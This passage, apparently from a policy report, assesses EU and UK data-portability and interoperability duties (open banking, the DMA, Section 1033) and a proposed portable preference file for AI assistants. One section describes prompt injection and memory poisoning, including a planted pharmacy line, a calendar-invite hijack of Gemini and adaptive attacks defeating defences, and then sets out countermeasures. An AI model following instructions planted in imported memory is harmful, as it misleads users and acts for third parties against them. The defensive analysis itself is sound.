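Do Not Track and GPC are nearly the same line of text, so technology does not explain why Do Not Track failed and GPC gained some force. GPC has a single meaning: the person opts out of the sale and sharing of their data. The law defines what a business must do when it receives the signal. Outsiders can test much of the result, because the website's record and its trackers are visible in the visitor's own browser. If researchers or officials find that the third character of that record has not changed, the company cannot claim that it understood the user differently.

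Line 8 of the example file, "Do not train on my chats", has the first of these features, and lawmakers could easily add the second by defining what counts as training. Compliance is harder to test because training happens on the provider's computers, where Ana cannot watch it, so a regulator would have to inspect the provider's records.

Line 6 is less simple but easier to test. An auditor could give an assistant a test account and the 50-euro limit, tell it to buy something for 60 euros, and see whether it asks for approval first. Because assistants do not always behave the same way, the auditor would need to repeat the test, and the law would need to set a maximum number of failures.

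An instruction such as "answer briefly" has no fixed meaning and no obvious test for compliance. A law could require a provider to read it, but a regulator would struggle to prove that the provider had disobeyed it.

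## What people and firms have done with the access these laws created

PSD2 has applied since 2018 and the DMA's main duties since March 2024, long enough to produce some evidence. Some of the available figures measure whether new firms enter a market, others whether users switch to them, and others whether users gain control over their data or money.

Entry, switching and user control can each happen without the others. A start-up can connect to every bank in Spain and attract hardly any customers, and someone can switch to a browser that treats their data no better than the old one did. The competition argument for a mandate on AI assistants depends on entry and switching, while the control argument depends on whether users gain control.

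### Open banking in the UK

The UK's nine largest account providers report their figures to Open Banking Limited, the body that maintains their common API standard. In June 2026 it counted 40.16 million payments and 18.81 million "user connections". Apps made 2.81 billion requests to the banks' APIs that month and 3.13 billion in October, according to Open Banking Limited's *API Performance Stats*.

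Open banking has grown fast in the UK. FF News' *UK reaches 7 million Open Banking users milestone* reported the first 7 million connections in early 2023. Joachim's *Open banking in 2025* gives a figure of 16.5 million for December 2025, up from 12.1 million a year earlier. Payments rose by 57% in 2025, to 351 million.

Open Banking Limited described the total of 15.16 million in July 2025 as "nearly one in three adults", but according to a footnote in Open Banking Limited (2025), the figure counts connections, not individuals. Someone who links accounts at Halifax and Lloyds to one budgeting app counts twice, although the two brands belong to the same group. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Open banking* also refers to "more than 16 million users". If the average user had linked one and a half brands, 15.16 million connections would be about 10 million people, or closer to one adult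 in five. The count also includes small businesses and leaves out every bank beyond the nine, so it could overstate or understate the number of people.

API requests are a worse measure of how much people use open banking. In June there were about 150 requests but only two payments per connection. Budgeting apps can refresh a balance several times a day without the customer doing anything, and about four-fifths of requests in 2025 were for account information.

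The UK figures are good evidence that firms have entered the market. In August 2026, Open Banking Limited listed 238 third-party providers and 140 regulated firms with at least one product that customers could use. At least 98 of the third-party providers therefore had no such product, and more if any of the 140 firms were banks, so the number of licences overstates the number of working services.

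The UK order was meant to strengthen competition between banks, but none of these figures measures whether people switched banks. A customer who connects a budgeting app normally keeps the account it reads, and someone who pays a shop through open banking may be replacing a card payment.

The best UK evidence on control comes from variable recurring payments, which let a payment company move money repeatedly within limits the customer has approved. Customers made 7.73 million of these payments in June 2026, about 19% of all open banking payments, and the volume nearly doubled in 2025. According to Open Banking Limited, customers can see their active permissions in the banking app and change or cancel them at any time. People therefore use standing limits widely, though only for transfers between their own accounts. Many may have wanted automatic savings and accepted the limits as part of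 the set-up.

### The EU's mixed results

In its 2023 evaluation of PSD2, the main official assessment for the EU, the European Commission reported that hundreds of new non-bank providers were serving millions of customers. But it described the results of open banking as mixed and found problems with the performance of banks' interfaces.

The European Commission's *Considerations on COM(2023)367* (2023) says that PSD2 met many of its aims but fell short on using open banking to improve competition. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's evaluations, described the aims of consumer protection, innovation and a level playing field as "only partially achieved".

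The evaluation therefore provides much stronger evidence of new companies entering the market than of customers switching, and even the entry may be partly due to other causes. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023), people were also using cards and other digital payments more during those years, which would have attracted new payment companies without any duty on banks.

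### Investment, and who gains from sharing

In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2025) compared countries and found that 49 had adopted open banking policies. They also found that venture capital investment in fintechs, companies that offer financial services through new technology, rose after adoption. Because many countries acted at different times, a single event such as the pandemic is less likely to explain the rise.

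The study also finds that public attitudes to sharing data help predict which countries adopt a policy, so adopters may have been more promising places for fintechs even without the policy. Investment is also only an early sign of entry, since a funded company may never attract many customers.

The same study uses detailed UK data to examine customers' behavior more directly. Consumers used open banking to get both financial advice and credit, and small businesses formed relationships with new fintech lenders. The small-business finding is the best evidence here of customers taking business to a new firm, though a business can borrow from a fintech and still keep its bank.

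In the study's economic model, everyone gains when people share data to get advice. When they share it to get credit, competition increases, but customers who are expensive to serve or who value their privacy pay higher prices, which offsets part of the benefit.

He, Huang and Zhou (2023), in *Open Banking*, explain how sharing could even hurt all borrowers. In their model, a bank and a fintech compete to lend to the bank's customers. The bank has their transaction records, and shared data helps the fintech judge who will repay. The outcome depends on how good the fintech becomes:

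- If sharing makes the two lenders about equally good at judging borrowers, they compete harder and interest rates fall.
- If it makes the fintech much better, the bank has to worry that any customer it wins is one the fintech turned down. It bids more cautiously, and the fintech can charge more because its rival has pulled back.

Letting customers decide whether to share does not remove the problem, because lenders learn something from a refusal. In an invented example, 20 of 100 borrowers would default. Reliable borrowers have more to gain from showing their records, so 60 of the 80 reliable ones share their data, while only 5 of the other 20 do. Of the 35 who refuse, 15 would default, a rate of 43% compared with 20% for the whole group. A reliable borrower who refuses only for privacy therefore looks risky and pays more for credit.

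This theory is about loans, and an assistant has no reason to charge a user more after reading "Answer briefly" in their file. The theory could matter if the same file went to companies that use personal information to set prices. An insurer that invited customers to share their assistant's memory might draw conclusions about anyone who declined, including someone whose file says "I have a heart condition".

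### The DMA's first two years

Most of the DMA figures come from the European Commission's staff document of April 2026. The Commission enforces the law and has an interest in showing that it works. Many of the underlying numbers come from gatekeepers or from companies that benefit from the law.

| Figure | Who supplied it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 companies connected to portability APIs | Commission | Entry |
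| "Thousands" of people downloading their data | Commission | Use of portability, which may lead to switching |
| 102 interoperability requests to Apple, May to December 2025 | Apple | Attempted entry |
| 57 public requests to Alphabet by March 2026 | Alphabet's request portal | Attempted entry |
| Two messaging services connected to WhatsApp | Commission | Entry |
| 250% surge in new users of the Aloha browser | Aloha | Trying an alternative |
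| Daily Firefox users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France | Mozilla | Switching |
| Over 45% refuse data combination at some gatekeepers, up to 90% in some cases | Commission monitoring | Control |

The companies using the portability APIs are mostly small, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). That is encouraging, since small firms have the least power to negotiate access themselves. But it is hard to tell from the number of connections whether any of them has a sustainable business.

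The requests to gatekeepers show that developers want access to operating systems. Apple released solutions in response to 22 requests, including a tool that lets other companies' alarm clock apps work without keeping the screen on all night. Some of the 22 may date from before May 2025, so Apple may have satisfied fewer than 22 of the 102. Microsoft released seven solutions.

Alphabet released no interoperability solutions in response to requests. That could mean that Google resisted, that developers asked for things Android already allowed, or that solutions were still in progress. Rivals will get eleven Android features because the European Commission ordered Google to provide them.

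The messaging services BirdyChat and Haiket connected to WhatsApp in November 2025, 20 months after Meta published its terms. BirdyChat builds messaging into a set of work tools, and Haiket focuses on voice messages, which it transcribes. Other messaging providers have expressed interest but have not connected. The Commission says the launches confirm demand for interoperability, but without user numbers they show only that two start-ups expect it.

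Alternative app stores have a similar record. Apple's store used to be the only one on iPhones, but at least five others have now opened. The Commission says public data on how many people use them is hard to obtain.

Portability at least has a rough count of users, and it is tiny. If "thousands" meant 10,000 people, that would be about 0.02% of the users of a single service at the DMA's threshold of 45 million, and the Commission's figure covers several services. Downloading data makes switching easier, but some of those people may have only wanted a backup of their photographs and not left the service.

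The browser figures look much better. The DMA requires Apple and Google to show users a choice screen, a list of browsers in random order from which they pick a default. Opera reported a 164% increase in the inflow of new EU iPhone users on 18 March 2024, 11 days after the duty took effect. But Opera's percentage is hard to interpret without the starting number, since it could mean going from 100 new users a day to 264, or from 10,000 to 26,400. Some of the people who tried a new browser in the first fortnight probably went back to Safari.

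Mozilla's figure is stronger because it counts people who use Firefox each day, and Mozilla published it a year after the screens appeared. But it covers only iPhones in two countries, and Mozilla gains from publicising success. A better test would compare browsers' market shares with those in similar countries that had no choice screen. The reports are all consistent, so the screens probably led some users to switch browsers, but the figures do not show how many stayed or how much market share the largest browsers lost.

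People's refusals to let companies combine their data are the clearest evidence that they used a form of control. When companies asked users directly, in many cases around half or more said no. The Commission gives these rates for "some gatekeepers" and publishes no average, so they may be the most striking examples. The wording and layout of a screen also affect the answer. The Commission found that Meta broke the rules by making people choose between agreeing to data combination and paying for a subscription. Since January 2026, Meta has offered a third option with less personalised advertising.

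A user who refuses stops a gatekeeper from combining data but doesn't tell it how the service should behave. The line in the example file most like such a refusal is "Do not train on my chats". If providers had to ask every user for permission to train on their chats, experience with the DMA suggests that many would refuse. A duty to accept files would affect only the people who had written one.

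### A simulation of portable profiles

The usual argument for portability assumes that a new service works better for people who bring their data with them. Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, using simulated users of recommenders, which are programs that choose which films, books or games to show somebody.

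The researchers built each simulated person's tastes from real data on films, books or video games. Everyone started with a general recommender and, after a short warm-up, could switch to a second one that specialised in a single genre, such as romance films or platform games. The simulation lasted 30 days, with five recommendations a day. A person considered switching when their satisfaction, measured by how well the recommendations matched their tastes, fell below a fixed level.

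The researchers varied whether people's click history was transferred to the new recommender and whether the old one kept a copy. They tested each of the four combinations with three common recommendation methods on all three datasets, 36 scenarios in all, and compared the results with a baseline that had only the general recommender.

The table below shows the most extreme case, which used the video game data and a method that recommends items based on a person's own past choices. "Niche users" are those whose favourite genre is the specialist's.

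| Does the history move with the user? | Does the old service keep it? | Niche users' satisfaction | Other users' satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | +192.2% | −3.4% |
| No | No | +192.2% | −17.5% |
| Yes | No | +28.2% | −26.4% |
| Yes | Yes | +22.2% | −12.5% |

Niche users gained in 35 of the 36 scenarios, while other users gained in only seven. The gains for niche users were generally largest when their history did not move with them. Makers of niche films and games usually did better than before and makers of mainstream ones usually did worse, but the portability rules had no consistent effect on either group.

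The researchers had expected niche users to lose out when they could not bring their data, but found the opposite. They attribute this to portability filling the specialist recommender with irrelevant history. Curious mainstream players try the platform-game recommender and bring their clicks on other genres, which distort the recommendations for people who like platform games. With the book data, where the two groups had similar tastes, the rules made little difference.

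The gains also went to very few people, as only 321 of the 16,160 users in the video game data were niche users. Multiplying each group's average change by its size gives niche users a total gain about two-thirds as large as everyone else's total loss in the first row of the table. In the third row, where users own their data and take it with them, the gain is little more than 1% of the loss.

The simulation probably makes people far too willing to switch. Users considered moving when their satisfaction fell below 0.2, and average satisfaction with the general recommender alone was already below that in 16 of the 18 groups. Real people who are mildly dissatisfied mostly do nothing, so a real specialist recommender would receive fewer curious visitors and less irrelevant data. The model also fixes the two recommenders in advance, so it cannot show whether portability would encourage new ones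 to appear.

Buhayh and colleagues still support people's right to move and delete their data, for reasons other than accuracy. They think the receiving service should be selective about what it takes in and keeps. They also argue that a choice of services helps most users with unusual tastes, even when their data cannot move. This is a reason to prefer measures like the Android decision, which makes rival assistants easier to use, over a simple duty to export.

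A duty to accept imported memory could make an assistant's answers worse if it required the assistant to use all of that memory, especially if the old assistant had inferred most of it from unrelated chats. An eight-line file of what the user considers relevant would avoid much of this problem.

### Why uptake is low where it is low

Gatekeepers and their supporters told the Commission that regulators overestimate demand for interoperability. The "thousands" of people using the portability tools and the survey in which consumers showed limited interest in connecting social networks are consistent with that view. Developers' requests to Apple are evidence against it, but they show demand from companies, and consumers may be less interested.

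Others blame poor implementation. Some respondents said that small firms have to spend heavily to invoke their rights, partly because nobody is sure how far the rights extend. Obstacles from banks and platforms may also explain some of the low use. The UK figures are consistent with this explanation. The nine banks there share one standard, their APIs responded in about a third of a second on average in October 2026, and use keeps growing. A fair test would require measuring use the same way in EU countries, where standards vary.

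Awareness and trust may matter as much as technical quality. The Commission plans to do more to tell start-ups and consumers about the DMA's benefits. It also proposed the permissions dashboard for bank customers partly to increase their trust in open banking, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)365* (2023).

The Commission emphasises how little time has passed, since its review covers only two years of the DMA's duties. Some tools are even newer, such as a system for moving data between iPhones and Android phones, which Apple and Google released as a test version only in December 2025. Open banking in the UK took about five years to reach 7 million connections, then added nearly 12 million in the next three and a half. The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* describes this growth as steady. A review of UK open banking after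 two years would have missed most of it. But if portability still has only thousands of users at the next DMA review in 2029, lack of demand will be a much better explanation for low use than lack of time.

The effort each measure requires probably explains more of the difference than any of these. Choice screens and consent screens appear automatically, and one tap is enough. To use portability, a person has to know that the right exists, find a company that can use the data and authorise the transfer. A duty to accept preference files would at first require effort much closer to that of portability, because people would have to write a file.

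## What opening systems costs in security and privacy

Some steps that discourage people from sharing their data, such as confirming their identity with their bank, exist to keep criminals out. Banking is the best place to measure their effect, because EU payment companies must report fraud to their supervisors.

### Before PSD2, apps logged in as the customer

Before PSD2, most banks offered budgeting apps no interface, so customers gave the app their online banking password, and the app logged in as them and copied the figures from the screen. Shoppers using the German payment service Sofort similarly entered their banking login and a one-time code on its page, and Sofort placed the transfer.

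This screen scraping gave the app far more power than it needed. To let an app read one account, Ana had to give it a password that opened all of them. The bank saw an ordinary login and could not easily tell the app from Ana or from a thief. To cut off one app, she had to change her password, which cut off the others too. She also got used to typing her bank password on other companies' pages, a habit that phishing exploits.

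PSD2's certificates and limited access deal with most of these problems, but licensing can't guarantee that an app will keep the data safe once it has a copy.

### What stronger authentication achieved

In their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank compare payments with and without strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of identity. They report that payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) reached 4.2 billion euros in 2024, 17% more than in 2023 but still only about 2 euros in every 100,000 paid.

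| 2024 | Card payments | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fraud | €1.3 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Fraud per €100,000 paid | About €33 | About €1 |
| Share of electronic payments authenticated, by value | About 64% | 77% |
| Fraud rate without the check, within the area | Twice as high | Lower |
| Customers' share of losses | 38% | About 85% |

The card figures are good evidence that the check works. Banks may skip it for some payments they consider low-risk, which should make unchecked payments look safer, yet unchecked payments had twice the fraud rate of checked ones. Payments to recipients outside the area, where the law may not require the check, had about 17 times the domestic fraud rate, though they probably differ in other ways too.

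Among credit transfers, by contrast, there is more fraud in the authenticated ones. The EBA and ECB explain that banks usually apply authentication to larger or riskier transfers. Many exempt transfers move between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems, which attract fewer criminals. The comparison therefore can't show how well authentication protects transfers.

Criminals can also get around the check by persuading the account holder, who will pass every identity test, to make the payment. This kind of manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of credit transfer fraud in 2023 and 74% in 2024. According to EBA (2025), these scams are the main reason customers bore most of the losses on credit transfers.

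The joint report does not separate out payments that customers made through third-party apps, so it cannot show whether licensed access increased fraud. It also omits other harms, such as a budgeting app leaking someone's transactions. The overall fraud rate stayed at about 0.002% from 2022 to 2024, which rules out a large surge from any source but not a small effect.

The Commission's 2023 evaluation of PSD2 estimated that payment companies spent about 5 billion euros to introduce strong authentication, and that this authentication prevents about 0.9 billion euros of fraud a year. The investment would pay for itself in five to six years, not counting running costs and the purchases that customers abandon at the extra step. Banks' interfaces for apps cost about another 2.2 billion euros to build.

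### Google's case against the Android decision

Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, published on the day of the Android decision, argues that the decision removes protections that already work, because outside apps would get sensitive permissions without the vetting that phone makers now do.

Two of Google's Android security managers gave a fuller account in August. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, write that tens of millions of people already use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android. Each app runs in a sandbox, a sealed area that keeps it away from other apps' data. Phone makers can give an assistant deeper access after vetting its developer. They object to five aspects of the new arrangement:

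- Certification does not cover the live feed from the microphone, camera and screen. They fear that any unvetted app could get continuous, hidden access, which is what makers of malware want.
- Google must give users a way to bypass certification and grant even restricted features, such as screen automation, to any app. A scammer could talk a victim into doing so.
- Independent bodies could certify assistants without oversight by Google or phone makers. Google wants to keep the final decision on approval, suspension and revocation.
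- Hidden instructions in an email or web page could hijack an assistant that has deep access to the phone. Standards for securing AI agents are still at an early stage.
- The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, requires them to be secure by design. Opening powerful functions to more apps pulls in the other direction.

### The Commission's answer, and the evidence on both sides

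The European Commission relies on user consent and on certification for the five restricted features, and says EU privacy law and the Cyber Resilience Act still apply. Its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) calls the safeguards "robust" but gives no test results. When Wolters Kluwer published its commentary six days later, the Commission had not yet released its full reasoning.

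Kleidermacher and Liderman of Google cite annual scam losses of $442 billion worldwide and a survey in which 44% of people encountered a mobile scam every day. These figures show that fraud is common, but not how much a rival assistant with system access would add to it. Twelve security specialists signed their call for the Commission to consult experts. The signatories know the field, though several work for companies that test or certify products and might gain business from stricter requirements.

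The objection to the bypass is the strongest, because the payment figures show that criminals are good at getting people to approve things, and a consent screen cannot detect whether a user has been deceived. The complaint about outside certifiers is weaker, because Google approves those bodies and can revoke the certificates they issue.

Hijacking is a danger, and it affects Google's Gemini too. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that a malicious calendar invitation could make Gemini delete events or operate smart-home devices. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, and Google added protections after they reported the problem. Their results support testing every assistant with deep access, including Google's.

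Critics of the draft suggested other ways to reduce the risk. Apple argued that people cannot meaningfully manage lasting permissions for many apps at once. It proposed that a rival assistant send its request to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would carry out only what the user had authorised. The rival would never handle the raw data, but its quality would depend on an agent built by the gatekeeper. Article 6(7) is meant to reduce that kind of dependence.

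*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, proposed two tiers, with open access at the level of ordinary apps and certification under the Cyber Resilience Act for deep system access. The final decision also has tiers, but it gives Google the leading role in certification. EPICENTER's version would be fairer to rivals if public certifiers could learn to test agents quickly enough.

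The dispute over search data should be easier to settle, because researchers could test much of it by trying to identify people in a sample of the data. Google says the data it must share with rivals is not adequately anonymised. The European Commission says it developed a multi-layered anonymisation method with privacy experts, and that Google can assess whether a recipient poses serious security or data protection risks before sharing data with it. The Commission may also revise the method after an independent evaluation.

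### How a wallet can reveal someone without naming them

The identity wallet releases very little data, but cryptographers have shown that it could still let companies track a person. Suppose Ana proves to a social network, and later to a wine shop, that she is over 18. Neither learns her name, but if her wallet sends both the same signed list of hashes, they could compare signatures and discover that they have the same customer. The issuer, which knows it gave that signature to Ana, could tell them her name.

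In *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF* (2024), Baum, Blazy, Camenisch and colleagues argued that the technical framework for the EU's digital identity wallet did not meet one of the regulation's privacy requirements. When a service does not need to identify the user, the regulation requires techniques that prevent the user's separate uses of the wallet from being linked. The cryptographers recommended anonymous credentials, which let the wallet prove that it holds a valid signature without showing the signature. Each proof looks different, so comparing proofs does not reveal that they came from the same wallet.

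The framework's main response is to give the wallet a batch of attestations and use each one once. The network and the wine shop then see different signatures and cannot match them. The issuer can still match them if a service shares its records, because it knows which signatures it gave Ana. Anonymous credentials would prevent this, but the security chips in most phones do not support the cryptography that the group preferred. In 2025 Google released open-source software that produces similar proofs from ordinary signatures, which reduces this obstacle.

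Privacy groups also worry about services that request more data than they need. The law forbids a service from requesting data it has not registered, but a service could register a full date of birth when it only needs to know that the user is an adult. Member states can choose whether to issue certificates listing the data each service has registered. Without a certificate, it is harder for a wallet to check a request automatically, and someone halfway through signing up will probably approve it.

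A preference file would have the same problem, and cryptography could not fix it. Few people share Ana's exact combination of a vegetarian diet, a heart condition and a 50-euro limit, so two companies that received the whole file could recognise her from its contents. To prevent this, the companies would have to receive fewer lines of the file.

### A file that plants instructions

When a bank's software receives a payment order, it treats the recipient's name as data, whatever the name is. A language model has no firm boundary between data and instructions. It reads the user's request, a web page and an imported file as text, and may follow an instruction in any of them. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material the model will read.

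An ordinary prompt injection usually lasts for one conversation. Memory poisoning plants text in the assistant's memory, so it returns in later chats. An imported preference file could have the same effect. Suppose Ana downloads a preference file from a website, and somebody has added a line to it that recommends one online pharmacy. Her assistant would treat that line as her own preference every time she asked about medicine.

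Companies already try to influence what assistants remember. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that over 60 days it had found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source. Many were hidden behind buttons for summarising a page with AI. Microsoft counted attempts, not how many assistants stored the instruction.

Laboratory attacks have often succeeded, at least in favourable conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) re-examined one such attack using agents that work with health records. In earlier tests, the attack had planted false records in more than 95% of attempts and changed the agent's later behaviour in more than 70%. In the new tests, it was much less effective when the agent's memory already contained genuine entries that the agent could use instead of the false ones.

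That finding is reassuring for a large memory but less so for a short file. An assistant would probably read all nine lines of Ana's altered file each time, so the genuine lines would not displace the false one.

Training models to resist injections has helped, but it gives no guarantee. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser succeeded about 1% of the time, which it said was still a meaningful risk. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although developers had originally reported success rates near zero for most of them.

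### Defences for an imported file

A digital signature, which Ana's identity wallet could supply, would expose the ninth line if somebody added it after she signed. It would also expose a deletion, which can be just as harmful. Without "I have a heart condition", the assistant might suggest a cold remedy unsafe for her. But a signature does not help if Ana signs a bad file herself. It also remains valid on old copies, so an attacker could bring back the 50-euro limit after she has lowered it to 20. The file therefore needs a version number, and the assistant must reject earlier versions.

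A fixed schema limits a file to named fields with permitted values, such as "units: metric" or "purchase limit: 50 euros". Software can read these fields and reject anything else before the model sees the file, so an attacker has nowhere to write a new instruction. The attacker could still change a value, which is why the schema works best together with a signature. A schema also can't express every preference. "Answer briefly" fits into a field for length, but "be gentle when I ask about my father" would need a free-text field, which would again give attackers a place to write instructions.

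Ana can catch what software misses if the assistant shows her each new or changed line before it takes effect. She can review eight lines this way, but not thousands of automatic memory updates. As with bank authentication, someone who has deceived her can also get her to approve a change.

The strongest protection for permission lines is ordinary code outside the model, such as a payment program that checks each price against Ana's limit. If an injection takes over the model and attempts a 60-euro purchase that exceeds the limit, the program blocks it until Ana confirms it. The program must also keep a running total to catch purchases split into smaller orders. Raising the limit should require strong authentication, while lowering it should take one tap, since a thief would only want to raise it.

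Code can protect line 7, "Never write to my contacts unasked", in the same way, by holding every message until Ana approves it. It can do little to protect "Answer briefly", because there is no obvious way to test whether an answer follows it.

Protecting an assistant against prompt injection can make it measurably less useful. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system that separates the user's request from untrusted data and checks each action against rules in code. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test while guaranteeing that its security rules held, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Losing seven percentage points seems reasonable to protect payments and messages, but unnecessary for a question about metric units.

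### One file for health, money and contacts

A thief who steals the example file learns about Ana's health and that a purchase of 49 euros would escape her attention because it would not trigger a question. The file contains no bank balance or address book, which limits the damage. The personal data stores that Fenwick and colleagues propose would hold much more, and one attack on a person's store could expose information about most of their life.

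Providers already hold much of this information, and a breach at a large one could affect millions of people at once. Keeping the files on people's own phones would spread that risk, because an attacker would have to break into each phone. But this gives little protection if every provider keeps a copy. If Ana sends all eight lines to five assistants, her heart condition is recorded in six places, and her privacy depends on the least careful provider.

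The heart-condition line is also the one Ana has the best reason to share, since an assistant that suggests medicines or exercise needs it. An assistant that books trains does not. EU privacy law gives health data special protection and generally requires explicit consent or another specific ground to process it, so requiring providers to accept the whole file could push them into collecting data they have no use for. A safer rule would let Ana choose which lines to share, as a digital identity wallet does, and would forbid the assistant to demand the rest.

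## How regulated firms have limited the effect of the duties

A firm that has to open its system usually decides how to do so, and its choices can make access too slow, costly or awkward to be worth much. In the EU's review of the DMA, some respondents complained of "malicious and/or formalistic compliance tactics", according to the European Commission's staff document. Some of these respondents presumably compete with the gatekeepers, and a restriction that protects a firm's business can also have an honest reason.

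Firms have used seven main methods: extra steps, poor quality, price, eligibility terms, withholding a feature, exclusion by contract, and refusal on grounds of security or privacy.

### Extra steps

When a customer buys something through a payment initiation service, her bank could make her authenticate once to see her accounts and again to approve the payment, or ask her to confirm that she agreed to use the service. Each step takes seconds, but some customers will give up and pay by card.

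Since September 2019, PSD2's technical rules have forbidden banks from creating obstacles through the interfaces they build for apps. In a June 2020 opinion, the European Banking Authority (EBA) identified several practices as obstacles, including unnecessary repeated authentication and extra consent steps. Banks had to remove these obstacles because they broke the law, according to the EBA's *EBA calls on national authorities to take supervisory actions*. Eight months later, the European Banking Authority (2021) issued a second opinion on what national supervisors should do about the remaining obstacles. The EBA depends on those supervisors because it cannot fine banks itself.

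Banks can defend extra checks as protection against fraud, and the card figures show that authentication protects customers. But a bank learns very little from a second check moments after the first. Repeated requests to renew an app's access continued for longer, until the amendment of July 2023 stopped banks from making them early without evidence of fraud.

In 2024 the European Commission began investigating whether iPhone users could easily uninstall apps, change default settings and choose a browser. Apple then simplified its browser choice screen, made it easier to change the defaults for calls, messages and passwords, and let people uninstall Safari and the App Store. The Commission closed the case without a fine in April 2025, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Anyone with an iPhone could see these screens, which probably made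 the problem easier to prove and to fix.

### Interfaces that work badly

An interface can offer everything the law requires and still fail too often to support a good product. The Commission's 2023 evaluation of PSD2 found problems with the performance of banks' interfaces. The technical rules require each bank to publish quarterly statistics on availability and performance, but the figures are spread across the banks' own websites, so an EU-wide failure rate is hard to compile.

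Small failures add up for an app that depends on several banks. If Ana's budgeting app reads accounts at three banks, and each bank's interface works 98% of the time and fails independently of the others, all three are working at the same time only about 94% of the time. When one fails, Ana will probably blame the app rather than the bank.

A bank can blame an interface failure on ordinary technical faults, and outsiders can rarely tell neglect from intent. The agreed text of the new Payment Services Regulation avoids the question of intent by requiring the interface to perform at least as well as the bank's own online banking. The Council adopted the text in October 2026, more than seven years after the ban on obstacles took effect, but Parliament still had to approve it.

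### Charging for access

PSD2 makes access free, whereas American banks and fintechs are still disputing the price. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial law, gives customers a right to their account data. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued detailed rules that generally barred banks from charging for the required access. The first banks were due to comply on 1 April 2026.

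In July 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, sent price lists to data aggregators, the companies that connect fintechs to banks. Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025) put the charges at hundreds of millions of dollars, with higher fees for companies focused on payments.

JPMorgan justified the fees by the cost of maintaining its data-sharing tools and cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule*. BIIA's *Industry fears fees will hand advantage to incumbents over challengers* reports that a spokesperson also said charging would "incentivise more responsible data access behaviours". The bank received 1.89 billion requests in June, and UK figures suggest that apps make many requests without the customer doing anything. This is a reasonable argument for charging for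 excessive requests, but a weaker one for charging more to payments companies, some of which compete with the bank's own services.

The CFPB, under new leadership, had been asking a court to strike down its own rule. It changed course after the fees angered several allies of President Trump, including one of his sons, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Tells Judge It Plans to Redo Consumer Data Rights Rule* (2025). In August 2025 it began reconsidering the rule and asked for views on whether banks should be able to charge fees. A court then barred it from enforcing the old version while it did so. When the April 2026 deadline passed, the rule existed "on paper, but not in practice", according to *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) by the law firm Cozen O'Connor.

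In November 2025 JPMorgan announced agreements under which Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya pay for customer data. These four account for over 95% of the data requests to its systems. The MortgagePoint's *JPMorgan Chase, Fintechs Agree on Data Payments* (2025) quotes the bank's spokesman as saying, "The free market worked." The aggregators reportedly negotiated the prices down, but the terms are secret. EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan's 'open banking' fees are playing out* cites a CNBC estimate that Plaid could pay up to $300 million a year. At June's volume, that would be 1.3 cents per request if Plaid had made every request the bank received, and more if it had made only some of them. An aggregator has little bargaining power because it cannot get JPMorgan's customer data from another bank.

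The agreements may also influence the next rule. Justin Schardin, an analyst at CFRA, told Bloomberg Government that the CFPB would find it hard to block fees a second time if banks were already charging them. The agency sent a new proposal for White House review in early August 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026) but had not published the text by the middle of that month. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* reports that one option is to allow fees only above a number of free requests. Experts expect banks or fintechs to sue, depending on what the proposal says about fees (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

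A firm can also charge users for exercising a right. In October 2023, Meta announced that people would have to choose between letting it combine their data and paying for a subscription. The Commission fined Meta 200 million euros in April 2025, and nine months later Meta added an option with less personalised advertising. Meta, which had argued that the EU's highest court accepted paid alternatives in principle, is appealing.

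### Eligibility terms

Article 6(4) of the DMA requires Apple to let developers distribute iPhone apps outside its App Store. In April 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Apple's terms broke this rule in three ways:

- Developers had to accept business terms with a new charge, the Core Technology Fee.
- The eligibility requirements were too strict.
- Installing an app from outside the store was too burdensome and confusing for users.

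The fee was originally 50 cents for each first annual installation above one million. A free app with three million users would have cost its developer a million euros a year, even if it earned nothing. Apple says that its conditions protect users from malware and fraud and that the fee pays for technology developers use. Protecting users could justify vetting an app store that handles people's payments, but it does not justify the fee.

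The investigation was still open in July 2026, more than two years after the duty began. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google's certification scheme for rival assistants on Android resembles the review Apple requires for apps distributed outside its store.

The Commission has gone further in enforcing a related duty, which requires Apple to let developers tell customers about offers outside the App Store. In April 2025 it found that Apple's restrictions broke the law and that Apple had failed to show they were necessary and proportionate. It fined Apple 500 million euros, roughly half a day of the company's revenue. Apple has appealed, and in spring 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether Apple's new terms were good enough.

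### Withholding a feature

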